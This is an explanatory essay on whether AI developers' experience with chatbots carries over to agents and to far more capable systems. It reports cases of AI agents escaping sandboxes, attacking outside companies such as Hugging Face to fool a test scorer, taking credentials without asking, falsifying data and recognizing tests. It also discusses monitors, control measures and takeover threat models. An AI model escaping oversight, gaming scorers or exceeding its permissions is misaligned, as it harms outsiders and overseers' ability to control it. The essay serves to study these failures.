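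Training on the chats worked as well as training on the largest set of practice dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The researchers' introduction gives the rate after this training as zero, but their detailed results imply about 1%. The chats involved no tools, and the user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. So training on conversations can work, and the older chat data probably failed because it didn't address this kind of choice.

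Even chats on the right subject hardly helped without the final rewrite, in which a model revised each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. These results are consistent with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory if the shared element is a way of reasoning about rules. But on the surface, the practice dilemmas resembled the test far more than the chats did, and few people would have predicted that the chats would work so well.

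Training a model on near-copies of a test can also make the test useless as a warning, because the model may pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that closely resembled a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

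Two other remedies also worked without training the model on scenarios like those in the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, the model's conduct in the agentic tests improved slightly faster during training, even though the exercises never required the tools. Anthropic has moved its safety training towards agentic work both by making conversations more varied and by adding examples of agents at work.

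These experiments are good evidence about how to change scores in three fictional scenarios, but weaker evidence about real work. The scenarios give the AI a strong goal and an obvious unethical way to reach it, and the researchers think the model treated them like the opening of a dramatic story. Anthropic also designed the training and the tests, and ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models. In a later study, Anthropic searched a wider range of simulated deployments and found other worrying behaviour, despite substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The researchers were looking for failures in settings where they would do harm, so the study shows that problems remain but doesn't measure how common they are.

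### Chat training that reached the tools

*Before Retrieval Begins* provides evidence of transfer from outside the big developers. Its researchers trained models to refuse in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested them with tools on 296 kinds of harmful behaviour absent from the training. The share of harmful requests that the models acted on fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and only 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models still handled the harmless requests in the test as before, so they had not simply stopped using tools.

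This before-and-after comparison shows that text training can change what a model does with tools. But the researchers ran the training only once on each model, and results can vary from run to run. The same method gave inconclusive results in other models, so the researchers don't consider it a reliable safeguard.

Safety training also has to survive later training. Earlier studies of chat found that a small amount of further training could undo it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the gain in safety. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training, though that training also aimed at harmlessness, which made it a milder test.

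### How the newest models behave

Developers now report chat and agentic behavior separately in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often. Developers therefore can't use chat results in place of agentic ones.

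OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports separate tests for chat and agents. In these tests, Astra was at least as safe as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in chat and safer as an agent. OpenAI built both sets of tests from difficult examples of real use, so the results don't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, and the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of having tools.

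An agent that refuses harmful requests can still do damage during an innocent task, whereas in chat a person usually has to act on a harmful answer before anyone is hurt. OpenAI therefore also tested whether the models went beyond what they were allowed to do.

| Conduct tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
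| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first two tests are the best evidence that Astra's good conduct extends beyond its training, because OpenAI wrote them after the training had finished. OpenAI designed the third test after its agents attacked another company. It says it did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, although it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. We can't tell from these results how much chat training contributed, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models, including the examples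 from which Astra learned to use tools.

The last two rows suggest that instructions can partly make up for weaker training. Written rules cut Sol's rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra, which already asked for approval more reliably or otherwise avoided the harm.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, got less reassuring results. It gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation that seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

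OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But Astra did not always stay within its task in AISI's simulation, so its refusals in those tests did not guarantee that it would.

### When the model may know it is a test

Safety habits trained in conversation might also appear to hold only because a model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way. In AISI's tests, suspecting a test may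 have had the opposite effect. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and may have attacked for that reason.

In its most realistic test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. An automatic monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognizing the test therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, at least where the recognition appears in the written reasoning.

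The improvement was also uneven. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages without asking.

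## What AI developers' launches and incidents show about moving from chatbots to agents

An AI developer's staff decide which systems a model can reach, watch what it does there and shut it off when it goes wrong. They presumably get better with practice, and by 2025 the leading companies had years of practice with chatbots. The evidence on whether that practice helped them with agents comes mostly from the companies' own accounts of a few launches and accidents. It is more like a handful of case reports than the surgical records from Massachusetts.

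### The case for learning by release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that it had to keep deploying less powerful versions of its technology and learning from them. Otherwise, it said, the world might get only "one shot to get it right" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, a developer can only prepare by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

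Even when models improve gradually, the work of the staff who supervise them can change abruptly. A company can give a terminal and a set of passwords to the same model that was answering questions the day before. The model is no more capable, but the people supervising it have a different job. OpenAI concedes part of this when it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023 it also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

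Gradual releases also give the public and governments time to adapt. This part of OpenAI's case does not depend on transfer, because the extra time could be valuable even if the developer learned nothing.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 post. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company with that rule would learn mainly about problems that show up quickly and often, and could easily miss those that are rare or slow to appear.

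Anthropic seems less confident that it has learned enough. It writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in security, safeguards and alignment (making sure models don't cause harm on their own).

### How the job changes

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and fill in forms for a user. It was supposed to ask permission before consequential steps such as a purchase, and the user had to watch it do some tasks, such as sending email. These rules kept much of the chatbot arrangement, in which a person can check the model's output before it has consequences. That is harder to maintain when an agent works for hours or days.

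The table compares the two jobs from the developer's side.

| Part of the job | Chatbot | Agent | Shared or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | A few people try it first | The same | Shared |
| Watching for abuse | Staff look for users with harmful aims | The same, but the model may also do harm that no user wanted | Partly shared |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Stops the bad answers | Stops further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones | Partly shared |
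| What staff monitor | Messages and replies | Whole sequences of actions | New |
| Permissions | Mostly what the model may write | Also which files, accounts and networks it can reach | New |
| Who can be harmed | The user, or people the user deals with | Also outsiders with no connection to the product | New |
| Speed | A person usually reads an answer before acting on it | Many steps, perhaps by many copies at once, before anyone looks | New |
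| An impossible request | A refusal or a wrong answer | Possibly hours of looking for another way | New |
| When failures appear | Often after launch, when users complain | Often in training or testing | New |

The table suggests that much of the release routine should carry over from chatbots to agents, but staff would still have to learn most of what can go wrong. Several of the differences it lists became obvious only after an accident, so it would have been less useful for predicting the accidents than it is for explaining them.

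### The flattering chatbot

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to back them up, and it launched the update.

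OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so this failure occurred on the focal task, after several repetitions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem because it also measured what people liked.

OpenAI recovered quickly. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI mentions in a shorter account of the episode that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people could notice a problem.

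Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models before launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good.

A sycophancy test has limited use for an agent with access to a company's servers. The rule about blocking launches is broad enough to cover agents, since a tester's worry about how an agent treats passwords is the same kind of evidence as a worry about a chatbot's tone. But the rule applies when someone proposes a launch, and OpenAI's worst agent accident so far mainly involved a model it never meant to release.

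The quick recovery also depended on conditions that may not hold for agents. Users could see the flattery, and restoring the old model stopped it. When an agent breaks into an outside company during a test, there are no users to complain, and switching the agent off doesn't recover the data it took.

### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's best evidence for learning from deployment comes from a model it built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI told the model to post some results only in the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results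 on a public website, following the instructions for the benchmark it was working on.

OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. That is a natural way to supervise a chatbot or an agent doing a short task. However, the new model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved.

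OpenAI had given staff limited access to the model and was monitoring their use. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model was able to stop if the command had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and cited the episode in support of iterative deployment.

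The steps closely match those in the sycophancy episode: release to a few people, watch, withdraw, and write a test for what went wrong. OpenAI therefore used the same release routine for chatbots and agents, but it may not have learned the routine from chatbots, because software companies were testing products on small groups and withdrawing bad updates long before ChatGPT. OpenAI did learn the lesson about sequences of actions from the agent itself, which makes it focal experience. It learned that lesson in a trial among its own staff, so the episode is better evidence for small, closely watched trials than for public launches.

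### Safeguards that stayed with the products

In that account, published on July 20, 2026, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its security staff connected a group of OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software. It had put them in sandboxes without internet access and meant them to work separately, but the agents found ways to communicate and get online, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which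 evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. A chatbot given an impossible question usually does no harm beyond giving a bad answer, so years of launching chatbots would not have taught anyone to treat a broken test question as a security risk.

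OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test, using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
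| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and responders found signs of a serious compromise | Staff took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | No sign that staff noticed anything | Agents built a new message board and got online again |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

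Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In the sycophancy episode, too, people inside the company had noticed something odd, and the company went ahead with the launch. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It added that lesson to its launch procedure, but the people deciding a year later whether to stop a test were following a different procedure.

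The July 5 response looks a little like Osgood's interference, in which a familiar situation triggers a response that no longer fits. Closing the hole and removing stolen credentials makes sense against an outsider, but here the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to start more of them on the same kind of test. OpenAI says in the report that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. But this would be negative transfer only if people without the usual security training would have done better, and there is no reason to think they would have.

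The test lacked safeguards that OpenAI's finished products had. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with its products' software and standing instructions. It also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had left out the safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

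These figures suggest that OpenAI had developed useful tools through its experience with products but had not applied them where it needed them. Gick and Holyoak's subjects had similar trouble applying the fortress story to a new problem. The figures may overstate the benefit, though, because the hundredfold fall comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran itself after the incident, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received an alert on June 27 let the test continue.

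The hundredfold fall may not have come from experience with chatbots, either. OpenAI attributes it in one part of its technical report to the software around ChatGPT, and in another to the software around Codex, its coding agent. If the second attribution is more accurate, the useful experience came from launching an agent.

OpenAI has since required reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. When a severe alert arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has also isolated its tests more strictly, begun to decide in advance who can stop a run, and expanded training that rewards models for saying a task is broken. It paused some training of new models while it did this work.

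Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how well OpenAI's staff learned from earlier events. They spent six days at the company and concentrated on July 7 to 13, dates that OpenAI had set, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they have noted any omission that matters to their conclusions. The outside evidence is therefore about the agents. The only account of what the staff knew and did comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing those events.

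### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six test runs.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. One model attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was available. The third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the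 target was real.

The kind of feedback that exposed the flattering chatbot did not reveal any of these incidents. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. One company did learn from another's accident within two days, probably much faster than news of bile duct injuries travelled between surgeons.

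In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also described two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. If Anthropic had stopped at its first diagnosis, it would have fixed the network settings and learned little about the models. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has added a test with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution.

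Most of Anthropic's other changes are to how tests are run. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some of its own, until new protections were in place. A monitor now blocks an agent that tries to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution, check that the sandbox is closed before every test, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there isn't any.

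Anthropic had expected the growing use of agents to cause trouble, and that spring it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It writes that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. As at OpenAI, one part of the company had learned to take the risks of agents seriously, but the protection did not reach another part in time.

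### Whether launches were the relevant experience

The incidents at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests happened before or apart from any launch. The models ran without some or all of the safeguards that protect released products, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. So the incidents are weak evidence about whether launching chatbots prepares a company to launch agents. They concern testing a powerful agent safely, which is a different task.

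A defender of iterative deployment could even cite these incidents as support, since the released agents may have behaved better because years of launches had taught the companies how to protect a product. That may be right, but nobody has published the figures needed to check it. Harm from released agents is spread across many customers, some of whom may not notice it or have no reason to report it, whereas Anthropic could search the records of its own tests in a day or two.

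The difference between chat and agents doesn't explain the missing safeguards either. In May 2025, Anthropic began using filters on certain released models to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For the next eleven months, it did not run those filters on conversations between its models and contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those conversations were ordinary chats, so the company had not extended a chat safeguard even to other chats. In this case, and perhaps in the others, the safeguard didn't carry over because the work was internal rather than part of a product.

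Training may be a more relevant kind of experience than either launches or tests. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises with flaws that let a model cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on the causes of the incidents, although Anthropic ran it on its own models and another AI simulated the outside world.

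OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its records. During one of the training runs behind the research model in the Hugging Face attack, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and sometimes got rewards for it. If flawed exercises are a main cause, building and checking exercises is the useful practice. A company does this work far more often than it launches anything, so its staff have more chances to learn.

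Anthropic's history shows how such learning can fall behind a growing workload. The company has been building tools to catch cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated in ways it noticed only late. The tools improved with each generation, from a few automatic checks to a review of every exercise. But by spring 2026 the company was producing exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises it was using. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The team's learning curve might have looked flat or worse, even though its members knew more every month, because their workload was growing so fast.

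Comparing developers doesn't help much, because there are so few of them and these records include no company that launched equally powerful agents without ever having launched a chatbot, which is the comparison we would need. The companies with the most chatbot experience also tend to have the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. A simple count of accidents could therefore make experience look useless or even harmful, as it could for senior surgeons who take the hardest patients.

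### Too few cases to count

The record also omits most safe runs. Anthropic's review is a partial exception, since the company says it examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six breaches among those runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. But most of the runs may have had no open route to the internet. Judging how the models behave when a sandbox fails would require the breach rate among only the runs that had an open route, which could be far higher. Four of the six breaches also came from the same exercise, so they are hardly independent.

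Improvement would be hard to detect from counts this low. If Anthropic ran another 141,006 tests under the same conditions and nothing had improved, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding three or fewer breaches instead of six, even if each breach were independent. To know whether its changes are working, a developer will have to count more frequent events, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, much as a surgeon has to learn from leaks rather than deaths.

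Anthropic noticed that each newer model of the three behaved better than the last. The oldest continued after recognizing that its target was real, the next reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into this. Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and these three faced different situations.

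### The first cases on a new curve

It may make more sense to treat these incidents as the start of the developers' focal experience with powerful agents than as evidence of how much their experience with chatbots helped. Surgeons' bile duct injuries were likewise concentrated in their first few dozen laparoscopic operations. On that reading, the accidents of 2026 happened in the steep early part of the learning curve, and the new monitors and rules for stopping a test are the first things the companies learned from working with these agents.

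The surgical comparison may be too hopeful. Gallbladder anatomy stayed the same while surgeons practised, whereas AI models change between releases. OpenAI's earlier models stopped trying when they met a closed sandbox, but the next one spent an hour looking for a way out. A control that has worked many times may therefore fail on the next model, even if people use it in the same way. The agents' mistakes also affect outsiders, and Hugging Face, unlike a surgical patient, had not agreed to take part.

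How much a company learns from an accident also depends on whether it finds the right cause. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is a long time for a company that wants to resume testing. OpenAI resumed two days after its July outage, and its agents were back on the internet the day after that.

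In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Learning from experience takes repetition, and a developer can't count on many accidents that are serious enough to learn from and mild enough to recover from.

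## Whether experience with weaker AI systems prepares developers for far more capable ones

Nobody has launched a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, so researchers cannot study the first cases as they did for laparoscopic surgery. The evidence consists of arguments about what such a launch would involve and measurements of how fast AI systems have changed so far. Both sides accept that developers learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about whether it will be enough for a system that people could no longer correct.

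### Learning in small steps

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumes that AI develops in small steps, so that developers can rely on near transfer from each system to the next. A surgeon would rely on near transfer if she worked through a series of operations, each slightly different from the last, but on far transfer if she went straight from removing gallbladders to transplanting hearts.

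Small steps prepare developers only if they get feedback at every step, because small differences add up. Suppose 95% of what a developer's staff know about keeping one model safe is also true of the next. If they find and correct the 5% that no longer holds after each release, 95% of what they know will still apply at the start of the next one. If they never correct it, only about 36% of their original knowledge will still hold after 20 releases.

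Supporters expect to get that feedback. A commenter on a 2026 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, who argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early AGI that relies on such chances. Developers would give top priority to safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model, so they wouldn't have to get its training right the first time.

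More time with each kind of system should also help. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about AI risk, estimates that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's judgement, but few others have tried to quantify the value of related experience in AI.

Some researchers have become more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). The article argues that some of the biggest problems remain. The good behaviour of today's models cannot settle whether far more capable ones will be safe, because none of today's models has had a realistic opportunity to take over.

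### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers will lack feedback when they need it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can safely test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

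Their example is a co-worker called Bob whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so even if he behaved well, you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

A developer could try to test an AI by tricking it into believing it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI stupid enough to fall for the trick. Applying the result to a smarter AI would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

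This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. An AI might improve by the usual amount and, for the first time, be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Even that small improvement would greatly increase the harm a mistake could do, and might greatly change how the AI behaved.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) examines what has to go right the first time. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four ways AIs could have it.

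| What would lead to a takeover | Can people avoid reaching this point? |
|---|---|
| One AI tries, without help from others | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single AI |
| Several AIs coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping AIs from communicating would not be enough |
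| Several AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-period case, because people have time to notice and respond |

The last case leaves the most room for ordinary learning. If one AI escapes and another escapes six months later, staff can apply what they learned from the first escape to the second. In the first case, a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

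Carlsmith also separates the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try from the claim that they can't learn enough beforehand from safer situations. People often treat the two as one. The first claim alone is not very worrying. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but poison is very unlikely. People also landed on the moon on the first attempt, after practising in conditions that were similar enough and less dangerous.

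### Something learned, but perhaps not enough

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) defends the second claim with examples from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, an excellent understanding of the physics and years to prepare. That experience probably got the probe most of the way to Mars, but tests on Earth had not exactly reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

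Yudkowsky uses another probe, Viking 1, to answer people who plan to correct mistakes as they appear. The lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates. A plan to catch and fix misaligned models would fail in the same way if a model's first serious mistake, or its first serious attempt at deception, disabled the means of fixing it.

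He also thinks experience can do harm. In his account, the lessons French generals learned from the First World War made them wrongly confident in 1940. It is hard to know whether this was negative transfer in the strict sense.

These examples show that people with a lot of related experience can still fail at an unrepeatable task, but they don't show how often this happens. Viking 1 worked for six years before the fatal update, and Yudkowsky accepts that space probes succeed more often than not. One commenter on his essay points out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and that its plan worked.

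Yudkowsky's best answer is that engineers understood those probes far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. He and Soares add that even a well-tested theory can fail outside the conditions in which it was tested. Newton's physics made accurate predictions for generations, with only small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, but it would be useless for sending a parcel to another star at close to the speed of light.

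A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters even without such a change in conditions. If a developer has launched 12 systems without a catastrophe, and the 13th is just like them, the record rules out only risks above about 22% per launch, with 95% confidence. If the 13th can do something the others couldn't, the record doesn't rule out those higher risks either.

The best counterargument is that the critical try may come with warning. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be a series of systems with gradually improving chances of success. One with a 10% chance might try anyway, perhaps because it expects more capable AIs to replace it, and developers could learn from its failure. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts this but objects that an AI with a 95% chance would still face a new situation.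 The AIs that gave warning would also be the ones that were impatient or misjudged their chances, while an AI willing to wait would look safe.

A reply to Yudkowsky's essay gives a broader defence of preparation. The writer, who appears to be Marks, argues that besides studying weaker AIs, developers can use them to do safety research and can strengthen the world's defences. The value of stronger defences depends much less on whether one AI resembles the next, because a hospital that has repaired its computer security is harder for any AI to attack. He expects such work to reduce the risk substantially, though how much depends on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

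Several people in that discussion concluded that the disagreement is about quantity. Nearly everyone thinks that related experience has some value, but nobody has a defensible estimate of b2/b1, the ratio used earlier for surgeons, or knows how much preparation a superintelligence would require. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the researcher Evan Hubinger compares one plausible level of difficulty to the Apollo programme and argues that the evidence so far has done little to rule out that level. Stronger models may also recognize tests and be harder to monitor, which would make evidence from earlier systems less reliable.

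### How large the steps have been

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that the less an attempt resembles all the earlier attempts combined, the more it counts as a "first" try. This is close to asking how related the next system is to its predecessors. Developers can use capability scores as one way to check this before a launch.

The smoothest measure is the Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI builds by combining many tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024 and has since been 14 or 15 points a year. On this measure, each new system is modestly more capable than the last.

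METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In spring 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This is a small example of experience failing to carry over, because tests that had worked on weaker models no longer worked on a stronger one.

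These two measures may reflect the same progress on different scales. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by 24 points while METR's estimate doubled about six times, or roughly four points per doubling. METR later lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, which would hardly change this ratio. A steady rise on the index can therefore mean exponential growth in the length of task a model can do.

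Whether to measure growth in task length in doublings or in hours depends on the job. If each doubling required the same extra skill from staff, the steps would be equal and perhaps manageable. But for whoever checks the work, the number of hours matters. Recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months, and at that rate 16-hour tasks would grow to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, within a year. A supervisor who can read through two days of an agent's actions may need an entirely different method for three weeks of them.

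OpenAI's risk categories suggest larger steps. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk, the level below Critical. It first treated a model as High at launch in February 2026, and in September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. At its usual rate, Epoch's index would have risen by only about nine points in those seven months.

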